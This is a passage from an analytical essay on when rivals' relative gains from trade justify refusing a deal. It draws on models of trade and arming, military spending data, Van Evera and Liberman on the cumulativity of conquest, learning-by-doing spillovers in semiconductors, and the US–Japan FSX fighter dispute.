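Garfinkel and colleagues proved that both countries gain from trade if their resources are similar enough, and that the larger one prefers no trade if they are unequal enough. When the model is solved with *σ* = 4 and a 90% chance of conflict, the larger country prefers no trade only if it holds slightly more than 90% of the combined resources. With a 50% chance of conflict, the threshold is about 96%. If the inputs are close substitutes (*σ* = 20), there is less to gain from trade, but even then the threshold is about 85% when the chance of conflict is 90%. The larger country also prefers no trade over a wider range of resource splits when arms are more effective or the future matters more.

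SIPRI's figures for military spending and its share of GDP imply economies of about $31 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China, so the United States has about 61% of the total. Under this model's income mechanism, it would therefore have no reason to stop trading with China, even if conflict were very likely. That conclusion does not carry over to a wealthy state whose rival is a twentieth of its size.

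The result holds in several other standard models of trade, but it weakens when the countries expect to keep trading, because trade now makes the smaller country a better customer later. If the goods differ enough, the larger country never wants to refuse trade. A neutral third country also makes an embargo less attractive, because the smaller rival can trade with it instead, and this effect grows with the third country's size. The larger country would prefer a blockade that cuts its rival off from everyone, if it could impose one at no extra cost.

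The model probably overstates the danger in most real rivalries. In the example, a conflict gives a country with 5% of the resources at least a fifth of the two sides' combined output, but few territorial disputes put a fifth of a great power's output at risk. Garfinkel and colleagues found that their main results held when part of each country's output stays secure. But they fixed the probability of conflict, so in their model neither trade nor a stronger army can make war less likely.

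The historical cases fit the model only in part. Britain and Germany had economies of similar size before the First World War, and trade between them had nearly doubled since 1900. Britain kept trading with Germany even after it began preparing in 1912 for a possible war, as the model predicts for near equals. But the United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half between 1939 and 1941, when its economy was only four or five times the size of Japan's, well short of the 9 to 1 ratio that the model requires at *σ* = 4. Japan imported 90% of its petroleum, two thirds of that from the United States, and its navy needed the fuel. The oil's direct military use explains the embargo better than Japan's income gain does.

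### When trade changes the reward for arming

Trade can also make arming more attractive without giving either side a relative gain. In *Guns, Butter, and Openness*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2001) considered two countries that dispute land containing oil. Workers in each country can make butter or guns, and each country's share of the disputed oil depends on how many guns it has compared with the other. Both can trade oil and butter on the world market, at prices they are too small to affect.

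Making guns means giving up butter, so each country has more reason to arm when a unit of oil buys more butter. Suppose each country has 100 workers and spends half its income on oil and half on butter, *m* is 1, and all 100 units of oil are in dispute. Without trade, a unit of oil is worth 1.33 units of butter, and each country has 33 workers make guns. If oil sells for 2 units of butter abroad, each country has 50 workers make guns and still gets only half the oil. Both end up about 8% worse off than without trade. If oil sells for only 1 unit of butter, each country has 25 workers make guns, and both end up about 8% better off than without trade.

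In this example, trade harms both countries whenever the world price of oil is between 1.33 and 5.33 units of butter. Above 5.33, the money from oil exports outweighs the waste on guns. The two countries are identical throughout, so an official who only compared their gains would not notice when trade harms both.

It therefore matters whether the rivals sell or buy the resource they are fighting over. China and the Philippines dispute parts of the South China Sea that may hold oil, and both import most of the oil they use. On this reasoning, their access to imported oil makes the seabed less worth arming for. Yet importing a vital resource can also make a country afraid of losing access to it. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) describes a model by Bonfatti and O'Rourke in which an established power can blockade a rising one. If the rising power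 expects to depend more on imports over time, it may prefer to fight before it becomes more vulnerable.

#### Rivals that trade with each other

Large countries can affect world prices, which gives them a reason to arm less. *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2020) found that trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm, for any given level of arms on the other side. If the home state uses its arms to take oil from a rival that supplies it with machinery, the rival makes less machinery and the home state pays more to import it.

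This reverses when the rivals sell the same product to a third country. Taking the oil then weakens a competitor, which raises the price of the home state's own exports. Garfinkel and Syropoulos report evidence for both effects. They find that countries spend more on their militaries when trade with their rivals is costly, and less when trade with their friends is costly. Political hostility alone could produce the first pattern, since it gives governments reason both to obstruct trade and to buy weapons.

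#### Rivals that may choose war

*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models countries that first arm and then decide whether to fight or to negotiate a division of a disputed resource. War destroys part of the resource and ends trade. But a settlement lasts for only one period, so peace may require both sides to keep arming, whereas the winner of a war can stop.

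If war is very destructive, peace is stable however resources are divided, even when there is almost nothing to gain from trade. If war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can keep the peace by themselves. But if the two countries' goods are too similar for trade to be very valuable, moderate destruction preserves peace only when one country is much larger than the other. Countries of similar size arm most heavily against each other, so they have the most to save by winning a war that ends the arms race.

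In the 2022 model, trade is more attractive when the rivals are equal in size, but in the 2025 model equal size can make peace less stable. The 2025 result applies less to rivals with large nuclear arsenals, because a war between them would destroy so much that the savings on arms would not matter.

An official can decide which result to rely on by checking which conditions hold. The pessimistic results apply only if one country is many times larger than the other, trade makes a disputed resource more valuable, or the rivals compete for the same export customers. The optimistic results apply only if the home state can restore the balance for less than it gains, or if the rivals are large and buy different goods from each other.

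### Estimating the share that goes to arms

National military budgets are a reasonable starting point for *s*. In 2025, according to SIPRI, military spending was 3.1% of GDP in the United States, an estimated 1.7% in China and an estimated 7.5% in Russia. These are average shares, but the official needs the marginal share, which is the part of each extra dollar of income that goes to arms.

A country spends the same share of its gain on arms as it does of its whole economy if military spending grows exactly as fast as the economy. That is roughly what happened in China, where the military's estimated share of the economy was 1.7% in both 2016 and 2025, while military spending rose by 62% in real terms. If the official's rival behaves like China, it will spend about 0.34 of its gain of 20 on arms, and the home state will keep 9.66 of its own gain after matching that spending.

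Elsewhere the marginal share may be higher. *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI’s extended military expenditure data* found that middle powers' military spending tends to rise proportionally more than their income. The marginal share is the average share multiplied by the income elasticity of military spending, which is the percentage rise in spending for each 1% rise in income. With an average share of 1.7% and an elasticity of 1.5, *s* would be about 2.6%.

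Dividing the growth of a country's military budget by the growth of its economy can give a badly misleading estimate of how much of a new gain would go to arms. Russian military spending rose by 96% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while its share of GDP rose from 5.4% to 7.5%. By these figures, about 13% of Russia's additional output went to the military. But most of the rise in spending came from the decision to invade Ukraine, and Russia would probably have raised its military budget even without any new income from trade. The 13% is therefore a better guide to what a government at war can do than to how it would use the gain from one more deal.

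Secrecy about China's military spending makes little difference to the result. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts China's official 2025 budget at about $246.5 billion, compared with estimates of $335.5 billion from SIPRI and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The US Defense Department has estimated that true spending is 32% to 63% above the official figure, or up to about $400 billion. Across this range, *s* runs from about 1.2% to 2%. The home state in the example keeps between 9.6 and 9.8 if it matches the rival's arms spending one for one. If *s* is 2% and it has to spend 2.8 for every 1 the rival spends, it still keeps about 8.9.

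Who receives the gain can matter more. If it goes to households and firms, the government gets only the part it taxes. If it goes straight to the treasury, as with royalties on a state-owned gas field, the military's share of government spending is a better guide than its share of GDP. In Russia, the military received 20% of government spending in 2025. At *s* = 20%, the home state keeps 6 if it matches the rival's added arms spending one for one, and nothing if countering arms costs two and a half times as much as building them. Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, found that development aid, much of which goes to governments, is an important determinant of military spending. That supports treating money paid to a government separately from money its citizens earn, although aid and trade income may affect budgets differently.

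Finally, *s* depends on how threatened the rival feels. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that a one-percentage-point rise in a country's risk of a deadly military dispute increases its military spending by 3%. For a budget the size of China's, 3% is about $10 billion a year, roughly 30 times the $0.34 billion that a $20 billion gain would add at *s* = 1.7%. If refusing the deal raised the rival's sense of danger by more than about a thirtieth of a percentage point, the rival could end up spending more on arms than if the official had approved it. An average across 165 countries is only a rough guide to any one of them, and nobody can measure how a single refusal changes the risk of war. But counting only the arms that trade pays for, and not those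 that hostility provokes, biases the estimate towards refusal.

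## Check whether the gain helps its owner seize or hold more

If military spending takes 1.7% of the rival's gain of 20, the rival buys arms worth about 0.34, and the home state can match them cheaply. But if those arms helped the rival take a neighbouring province, and the province's factories then helped it take another, that small sum could lead to a large loss. Van Evera argued that cumulative resources make war more likely because they allow one conquest to help with the next.

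### How to tell whether a resource is cumulative

Van Evera adapted Dahl's work on inequality. Dahl contrasted cumulative inequalities with dispersed ones, in which an advantage in one resource brings no advantage in the others. Van Evera added a third possibility, a resource that weakens whoever takes it.

A resource's cumulativity is its usefulness for taking or protecting other resources, minus the cost of extracting it, which includes policing and governing the territory. Suppose a conquered region supplies steel worth 10 to the conqueror's war effort. If the garrison and officials cost 4, the region's cumulativity is +6. If they cost 10, it is zero. If they cost 15, it is −5, and holding the region weakens the conqueror.

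Gains vary greatly in how useful they are and how hard they are to control. Germany's arms industry would help a conqueror more than Cuba's tobacco would, and Kuwait's oil would need fewer police than Vietnam's harvest. Technology can also change how useful a gain is. Early in the Cold War, the United States relied on medium-range bombers that could reach the Soviet Union only from overseas bases. Those bases became less valuable once the United States had intercontinental bombers and missiles.

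Whether a gain is cumulative also depends on how easy conquest is. If neither side can break through the other's defences, extra steel will not help a state take much, and a state with less will not lose much. Where attackers usually win, a small advantage may decide who gets the next region.

A conqueror may get less from a resource than its previous owner did. Van Evera called this gap the transfer discount. If two rivals each have power of 100 and one seizes a region that had given the other 20, the loser falls to 80, but the conqueror may end up with less than 120.

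| What the conqueror gets from the region | Conqueror's power | Victim's power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 (no transfer discount) | 120 | 80 | 1.50 |
| 10 (a discount of 50%) | 110 | 80 | 1.38 |
| Nothing (a discount of 100%) | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| A net loss of 10 | 90 | 80 | 1.13 |

The conqueror moves ahead of its victim in every row, even when holding the region takes more power than it adds, because the victim has lost 20. But a third state with power of 100 has lost nothing, so a conqueror that gets nothing from the region is no stronger relative to that state than before.

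The discount is large when the conquered people are determined and able to resist, when the conqueror polices them badly, and when production needs a lot of local cooperation. Occasionally a resource is worth more to a conqueror than to its current owner. Van Evera suggested that Kashmir might strengthen Pakistan more than it strengthens India, because Pakistan could probably govern its Muslim-majority population more easily.

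### Why cumulative resources raise the stakes

Imagine two states that face a long series of disputes, each over territory worth 10. Let *d* be the difference between a state's chance of winning the next dispute if it has won the last one and its chance if it has lost. Winning today is then worth the territory plus *d* times the value of winning tomorrow. If every dispute is alike, that comes to

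stake = 10 / (1 − *d*)

When one result has no effect on the next, *d* is zero and the stake is 10. If a state wins 75% of the time after a victory and 25% after a defeat, *d* is 0.5 and the stake is 20. If those chances are 95% and 5%, the stake is 100. A conquest that weakens its owner makes *d* negative, so the dispute is worth less than the territory.

A government that would give up the territory when *d* is zero may therefore fight a major war over it when *d* is 0.9, and its rival faces the same stakes. This is why Van Evera expected cumulative resources to make states more eager both to expand and to stop others from expanding. States also have more reason to destroy what they cannot hold, as retreating armies do when they burn crops and factories.

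In the 1930s, German and Japanese leaders believed that a blockade could cripple their economies, and they wanted empires large enough to do without imports. American leaders resisted them partly because they feared what the Axis could do with the industry of Western Europe and East Asia. Both sides believed that whoever owned these resources could use them to threaten others.

### What Germany took from occupied Europe

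Van Evera considered industry by far the most cumulative resource of modern times. His main evidence came from Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). From each country's surrender to March 1944, Germany extracted an annual average of 33% of prewar national product, net of occupation costs, from France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Bohemia-Moravia (the Czech lands). The table compares this rate with what three of the warring powers mobilized at home.

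| | Share of prewar national product |
|---|---|
| Germany's net extraction from Belgium and the Netherlands | 44% each |
| Average for the six occupied economies | 33% |
| Germany's net extraction from Denmark | 19% |
| Britain at home, 1940–43 | 50% |
| Germany at home, 1940–43 | 52% |
| United States at home, 1942–43 | 67% |

Measured against Germany's domestic rate, the transfer discount was about 37% (1 − 33/52). By the American standard it was about half, which still leaves a large gain. The right standard would be what the French or Dutch government could have mobilized if it had stayed in the war, which nobody can observe.

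In France, most of this came through a bank account. After the armistice of 1940, Germany demanded 20 million Reichsmarks, or 400 million francs, a day. The Bank of France credited the money to the German authorities, who used the francs to buy goods, including weapons, from French firms. The collaborating Vichy government covered the cost with roughly equal parts taxes, bonds and newly created money. At first the Germans could not spend it all.

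White reports in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* that France's occupation payments to Germany rose from 36.8% of French output in 1941 to 55.5% in 1943. The 1943 figure is so high partly because the French economy was shrinking. Over the whole occupation, the payments came to 111% of 1939 output, or about 27% a year. Including the goods Germany looted in 1940 raises the total to 147%. By the best estimate, the reparations demanded of Germany after the First World War were about 83% of its GDP, and Germany did not pay them in full. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the occupation payments required French people to consume 16% less for 20 years.

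Germany needed few troops to collect all this. Vichy's leaders expected Britain to surrender and wanted a good place for France in a German Europe, and White describes their economic cooperation as voluntary and sometimes enthusiastic. The transfer discount would probably be larger for a conqueror whom people expect to lose.

Later research supports the view that occupied Europe mattered to the German war effort. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. But German control was incomplete, and in the Netherlands hidden production came to about 20–25% of agricultural output. Political choices also affected how much Germany obtained. Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its industrial output to Germany, while France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half.

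Germany went to war for land in the east. In August 1939 Hitler said he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again. Yet Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, notes that France supplied Germany with as much food as the whole occupied Soviet Union, and with more industrial materials. Poor farming regions had little surplus to take, and their economies tended to collapse under attack. German leaders correctly expected that conquest could supply their war effort, but they misjudged which conquests would do so.

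The gains did not win the war either. Before the war, the great powers that would fight on the Allied side had 2.4 times the combined output of the Axis powers. By Harrison's figures, the ratio fell to 2 in 1941, after Germany had taken France, and rose to 3.3 in 1944. American output had grown enormously by then, while output in occupied France fell every year.

### When occupiers could make conquest pay

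Liberman compared the German occupation of Western Europe with four other cases: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland under France and Belgium in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989. He counted what the occupier extracted and what it spent on control, but not the cost of the war itself or any response by other states.

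Liberman found that ruthless invaders could repress opposition and compel defeated societies to collaborate, although many scholars had assumed that strikes, sabotage and guerrilla attacks would wipe out the profit from occupying a modern nation. Modern economies also offered more to take and gave the occupier more ways to apply pressure. Factory workers who depend on wages and ration cards cannot strike for long because, unlike farmers, they cannot feed their families from their own land. Germany made little profit from Belgium in the First World War, and France and Belgium made little from the first phase of the Ruhr occupation. Liberman attributed both failures to a lack of ruthlessness. Overall, he estimated that a conquered industrial economy is worth about half as much to a state as a committed ally's.

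Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objected that this sample leans towards societies that are easy to occupy. It includes a country only if the invader won and then held enough ground to start extracting. France gave up after six weeks of fighting in 1940. Britain fought on, and a conquered Britain would probably have been harder to exploit. Germany's 33% is therefore probably too high for a population that has already shown it will make great sacrifices to keep an invader out.

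Brooks also found the Soviet case unconvincing. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but a 1988 report put its subsidy to its East European allies at $17 billion a year. RAND estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost as much as 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64% of that, or about 1.9% of national product, spent in Eastern Europe. Liberman had already argued that the allies' own military spending was worth more to Moscow than the subsidies. But the Soviet Union had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and it is doubtful how hard those countries' armies would have fought for it.

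In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Liberman's book, Alex Danchev argued that Liberman defined profit too narrowly, because conquerors usually provoke coalitions that defeat or exhaust them. Liberman had said much the same about most attempts at expansion. The narrow definition is still useful to a state that fears a rival, because the rival could conquer it before being defeated, as Germany conquered several of its neighbours in 1940 before losing in 1945.

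### Why conquest may add less power than it used to

Van Evera argued that seven developments had made many resources less cumulative in recent decades. He gave most weight to nuclear weapons. A great power with enough nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing an all-out attack, and gaining or losing a province hardly changes that ability. Missiles can also cross continents, so distant bases and buffer territory matter less. Israel had good reason to value the land it captured in 1967 as a buffer, but less reason once it had a nuclear deterrent.

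Nuclear deterrence protects only states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. Ukraine had neither when Russia invaded in 2022. Deterrence also depends on the weapons surviving a first strike. Technology for tracking every enemy missile submarine could be far more cumulative than any province, because it might allow its owner to disarm a rival.

Rich economies have also moved from heavy industry to production based on knowledge, which Van Evera thought much harder to run at gunpoint. They have become better at finding substitutes when supplies stop, so a state has less need of an empire to survive a blockade.

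Occupation has also become harder. Van Evera held that nationalism guarantees popular resistance, and that cheap small arms and land mines make it effective. He added that concern for human rights now keeps many conquerors from using the methods that would suppress this resistance. Conquered people also make poor soldiers for modern armoured war, which requires initiative, whereas ancient navies could use slaves to row galleys. And because governments can communicate quickly, an aggressor's targets can form a coalition before it defeats them one by one.

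The claim about nationalism looks too strong given Liberman's evidence. French nationalism was powerful in 1940, yet Germany extracted huge sums with a small garrison. Nationalism seems to have made occupation costly where the occupier held back or where guerrillas had countryside to hide in. Van Evera partly allowed for this when he named the growth of cities as one of two trends that raise cumulativity, since an occupier can police people more easily there.

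The other concerns the credibility of threats. When two states can destroy each other, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who has more weapons than on who seems more willing to use them. A reputation for carrying out threats could then help a state win successive disputes. But most of the evidence that Van Evera reviewed suggested that states gain little credibility by using force, because others pay little attention to how a state behaved in past crises. A government that accepts this evidence has little reason to fight a small war for its reputation.

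### Whether a conqueror could run a knowledge economy

Van Evera argues that engineers in knowledge-based industries need computers, scientific journals, foreign travel and contact with colleagues abroad, all of which resistance groups can use to organize. A conqueror must therefore either ban them and ruin the economy or allow them and risk losing control. Germany did not face this choice in 1940, because a steelworks could run without any of them.

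Liberman answered that the same technologies help the police. Cameras, hidden microphones and computerized records let an occupier watch far more people than informers could. He also thought that a society with few farmers would be especially vulnerable to an occupier who made people choose between working and starving. On this view, economic development has made conquest more profitable.

Brooks accepted that Liberman had rebutted Van Evera, but still concluded that advanced economies have become less profitable to conquer. His reasons would apply even if nobody resisted. A conqueror can ship food and machinery home, but many machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. Investors will not finance risky new products under a ruler who could confiscate the profits unchecked by courts or voters. Skilled work is also hard to supervise, because a guard can see whether a miner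 is digging but not whether a programmer staring at a screen is working. Closer monitoring tends to reduce innovation, so the conqueror loses some of the output it wants to take.

He also pointed out that companies now spread production over many countries. A state that conquered a car-making country in 1940 got nearly everything it needed to make cars. By the 1990s it might have captured only a transmission factory, with the engine plant in a second country and the body panels made in a third. The conqueror would then have to buy the missing parts, build new plants or conquer more countries. Foreign customers would look for a safer supplier.

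Brooks's points about investment and innovation matter most over decades. A conqueror fighting a four-year war may care only about what existing factories can produce, as Germany did. Dispersed production would hurt such a conqueror much sooner. Taiwan's most advanced chip factories, for example, rely on Dutch lithography machines and their manufacturer's continuing support. An invader who captured the factories undamaged might soon be unable to run them. But everyone else would lose the chips too, so the seizure could shift the balance of power even if the transfer discount were close to 100%.

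As Brooks himself noted, no conquest of a highly advanced economy since 1945 allows a proper test of his argument, and Eastern Europe, the nearest case, lagged far behind the West. His argument seems the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on how much people resist, but he reached it by deduction rather than from a record of occupations.

### How often governments have overstated cumulativity

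In *Causes of War*, Van Evera concluded that governments have overstated cumulativity more often than not, and that this error has caused a fair amount of avoidable conflict. He argued more broadly that, of the five conditions he thought make war more likely, only false optimism about the outcome is common today, but that policymakers often wrongly believe the others are present.

His best examples come from American policy in the Cold War. Supporters of the domino theory believed that if one poor country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. President Eisenhower also cited Indochina's tin and tungsten as a reason to hold it. In 1975 communist forces took power in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not follow, and Western industry managed without Indochina's minerals.

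American planners also worried that the Soviet Union could use bases in the Caribbean to stop reinforcements from reaching Europe, then seize Western Europe, then expand into North America. Each step sounds possible, but someone who hears them as one story can easily forget to multiply their probabilities. If each step had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be under 3%.

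Governments have also underestimated how much a gain would help a rival seize more. Britain and France let Germany take the Czech borderlands in 1938, and Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Three of the ten panzer divisions that led the attack on France in 1940 used vehicles that Germany had taken from Czechoslovakia. Van Evera himself says that those who thought industrial regions highly cumulative in the mid-twentieth century were right.

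The evidence for "more often than not" is thin. Van Evera relied mainly on other scholars' work on the Cold War and on great powers' general tendency to exaggerate. He acknowledged that the question had received little study and the answers were uncertain. His book uses both world wars, the Korean War and the 1967 Middle East war as test cases, but none of them separately tests the hypothesis about cumulative resources. A proper test would compare what leaders expected from a resource with what it later yielded, in crises that ended peacefully as well as in wars. It would also have to separate sincere beliefs from excuses, since a leader who already wants a war has good reason to exaggerate what victory will bring. Until then, an official should ask anyone who warns of a chain of losses to justify each step, but has no basis for dismissing the warning in advance.

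### Applying the test to a voluntary exchange

Unlike a conquered state, a seller keeps its territory and factories, so it avoids the loss of 20 that the victim suffers in the table above. But the buyer may gain more than a conqueror would, because it may avoid the transfer discount. It gets a working machine with spare parts and instructions, while a conqueror may get a damaged factory whose engineers have fled. Liberman, who found industrial conquest profitable, argued in an article on trade the same year that relative gains from trade matter little when there are several great powers.

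To apply Van Evera's theory to a sale, the official has to identify what the rival could take or hold only with the goods. A shipyard that can build landing craft matters a great deal if the rival claims a weakly defended island, but very little if its only hostile border runs through mountains. The official should then ask how much the island would add to the rival's strength, after subtracting the resources needed to occupy it. The official needs a separate estimate of whether the shipyard would also speed up the rival's peacetime growth.

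The formula for the stakes of a dispute shows roughly how strong the chain must be. Suppose the home state does not respond to the rival's 0.34 of new arms and loses ground worth 0.34 as a result. If each loss leads to another that is *d* times as large, the losses add up to 0.34 / (1 − *d*). They exceed the home state's gain of 10 only when *d* is above about 0.97, so each loss must be almost as large as the one before. If the deal instead gave the rival's army something that caused the home state an immediate loss of 5, the total losses would exceed the gain for any *d* above 0.5.

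## Check whether the gain raises the rival's rate of growth

Most gains from exchange do not involve conquest. For these, the official has to ask whether the exchange only makes the rival richer or also makes it grow faster.

### How a gain can feed on itself

The simplest way a gain can raise the rival's rate of growth is through reinvestment. If the rival's firms put their gain of 20 into factories that return 10% a year, and reinvest all the returns, the 20 becomes 52 after ten years. But the first computer-controlled lathe in a workshop saves more labour than the tenth, so returns fall as investment grows. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, an economy that saves a constant share of its income gradually returns to its old growth path after a windfall. Suppose capital earns a third of national income, machines lose 5% of their value each year, and growth in the workforce and technology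 together adds 3% a year to output. Relative to the economy, the extra output then shrinks by about 5% a year and halves in 13 years.

Practice is a second way. Learning by doing means that a producer's unit costs fall as its total output to date grows. The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright described the pattern in 1936, when he found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. In general,

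cost per unit = cost of the first unit × (total output)^(−*b*)

where *b* is about 0.32 if costs fall 20% with each doubling. A producer with twice its competitor's total output has costs 20% lower. With four times the output, which is two doublings, its costs are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the competitor's, or 36% lower. It can then cut its price, sell more, gain more experience and cut its price again.

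A head start alone is not enough to set this off. Suppose one firm starts a year before another and both build 100 aircraft a year. When the second firm finishes its first year, the totals are 200 and 100, and the leader's costs are 20% lower. Eight years later the totals are 1,000 and 900, and the leader's costs are only about 3% lower. To stay 36% cheaper, the leader must keep its total output at four times its rival's, so it has to keep outselling the rival four to one.

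Knowledge can also make further discovery easier. Suppose the amount a country adds to its knowledge each year is proportional to *A*^*φ*, where *A* is what it already knows, and a deal puts the rival 10% ahead of a home state with equally many researchers. If *φ* is 1, the lead stays at 10%. If *φ* is below 1, because the easy discoveries come first, the lead shrinks. It widens by itself only if *φ* is above 1, which is one reason AI systems that speed up AI research cause concern.

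### When a temporary advantage becomes permanent

Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, built learning by doing into a model of trade between two countries. Labour is the only input, and each industry locates in the country where its labour cost per unit is lower. A country's productivity in an industry depends on its experience, which is its own past output plus a fraction *δ* of the other country's. The value of *δ* ranges from 0, where a country learns nothing from foreign production, to 1, where it learns as much from foreign production as from its own.

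Suppose the two countries have equal wages, and each starts with the experience of making 100 machine tools. The rival's government then subsidizes its producers, who take the whole market and make another 300 before the subsidy ends, bringing the rival's total to 400. The table shows the effect on the home state if costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience.

| Share of learning that crosses the border (*δ*) | Home state's experience when the subsidy ends | Home state's cost disadvantage at that point | Disadvantage in the long run if the rival keeps the whole market |
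|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 56% | No limit |
| 1/3 | 200 | 25% | 42% |
| 2/3 | 300 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 400 | 0% | 0% |

A permanent lead in Krugman's model does not necessarily compound. In the top row, the home state's producers cannot return after the subsidy ends, so a temporary advantage becomes permanent. In the bottom row, they can start again on equal terms. In between, the rival keeps the industry, but its lead approaches a ceiling of (1/*δ*)^*b* because the home state also learns from each machine tool the rival makes.

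Wages set another limit. If *δ* is a third, the home state can win the industry back once its wages are about 30% below the rival's. As a country captures more industries, its wages rise, which makes the next industry harder to capture. Krugman showed that a government could nevertheless raise its country's share of world industry by protecting a few industries at a time and moving on to others as each became competitive. Many Americans believed that Japan was doing this.

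### How much learning crosses borders

The best evidence on *δ* comes from computer chips. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of output. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one, which puts *δ* at roughly a third. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from other firms in their own country.

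A spillover of a third has a large effect because most firms produce far less than all the others combined. Suppose one firm has made 20% of all the memory chips ever produced and another has made 10%. Without spillovers, the larger firm's costs would be 20% lower. With spillovers, the larger firm's experience is 20 plus a third of 80, or about 47, and the smaller firm's is 10 plus a third of 90, or 40, so the larger firm's costs are only about 5% lower.

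Whether a lead lasts also depends on whether learning carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that little did for memory chips, so every few years the competitors started again nearly level. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over throughout for EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off. He also found some indication that Japanese firms learned faster than others, whereas in Irwin and Klenow's data they did not. The studies cover different products, so both may be right, and an official should be wary of applying one estimate to semiconductors as a whole. Both studies found that foreign firms' experience is about as useful to a firm as that of domestic competitors.

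The 20% figure may be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects in memory chips after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that learning is fastest early in a product's life, so a lead is worth most then.

According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, costs fall because engineers deliberately work to raise the share of usable chips, not automatically as volume grows. Some of what they learn applies only to the plant where they work, so the company loses it when it moves the process elsewhere. A rival that buys a complete production line may therefore get much less than the seller's competence, but it will get a good deal more if the seller's engineers come too and stay for two years.

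Outside the chip industry, Edwin Mansfield found in a 1985 survey of 100 American firms that detailed information about a new product or process usually reached competitors within about a year. That information lets a follower skip many of the leader's mistakes, even if the follower can't yet make the product cheaply.

### Matthews on when relative gains matter

John Matthews brought the idea of self-reinforcing gains into the dispute between realists and institutionalists. In *Current Gains and Future Outcomes: When Cumulative Relative Gains Matter* (1996), he argued that states have reason to worry about relative gains when an advantage in one round of dealings improves a state's position in the next. If one round doesn't affect the next, a state can let its partner take the larger share without losing anything later. Matthews uses "cumulative" more broadly than Van Evera does, since an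 advantage can carry forward through a market as well as through an army.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon's model from the same year, has the same structure, with territory carrying forward. In an industry, the equivalent is the share of a lead in one product generation that survives into the next. This share replaces *d* in the formula for the stakes of a dispute. Irwin and Klenow's evidence suggests that it was small in memory chips, so winning one generation was worth little more than that generation's profits.

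Any test of Matthews's argument has to establish that gains are cumulative without relying on how governments behaved. Otherwise a researcher could infer cumulative gains from a government's refusal to cooperate, and then use those gains to explain the refusal. Learning rates and spillovers provide independent evidence, because economists can measure them without knowing what governments believed or did. But governments act on what they believe at the time, so one may refuse a deal because it thinks a gain will be cumulative, even if the gain later turns out to be one-off.

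Liberman, in the same issue of *International Security*, doubted that the problem would arise often, because he expected relative gains from trade to be low between the countries that most threaten each other. His point does not refute Matthews's, since a small gain can still matter if it compounds, but more of a small gain must carry over before refusal makes sense.

### American fears of Japan in the 1980s

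American policy towards Japanese high technology is a useful test because many officials expected Japan's gains to compound, and on the whole the gains did not. Japan began as a follower, but the National Academies describe a systematic effort in the 1970s to build a chip industry under the guidance of its trade ministry, MITI. By 1986 Japan had overtaken the United States in world chip sales.

Japan was an ally that relied on American protection, so few people feared a Japanese attack. Officials worried more about dependence, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that American weapons would soon need foreign chips. Two years later the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara boasted that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead. Borrus and Zysman (1991) warned in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* that economic decline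 and "failing technological leadership" would soon undermine American power.

Many Americans also thought that Japan had cheated. Bown and McCulloch (2009) describe American policies based on the premise that subsidies, industrial policy and currency manipulation had given Japanese industries an unfair advantage. That complaint is different from the fear that Japan's lead would grow, because a gain may compound or happen only once whether or not it was won fairly.

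Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) compared American policy on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Concern about Japan's relative gains appeared in all three disputes, but it shaped policy on aircraft and satellites far more than on television.

#### Fighter aircraft

In 1988 the United States and Japan agreed to develop a Japanese fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16, with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in charge. The Pentagon and the State Department wanted the deal for the sake of the alliance. The Commerce Department and many members of Congress feared that Japan would use what it learned to build an airliner industry that could compete with Boeing. The dispute was part of a wider one. By the end of the 1980s, according to Mastanduno (1998), in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, the U.S. government's economic and security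 agencies were in open conflict over whose aims should come first. In 1989 President Bush's administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American firms, and withheld some of the most sensitive software.

The fighter entered service in 2000 as the F-2. Japan bought 94 production aircraft instead of the roughly 130 it had planned, and each cost much more than an F-16. Mitsubishi later tried to build a regional airliner but cancelled the project in 2023 without delivering any aircraft.

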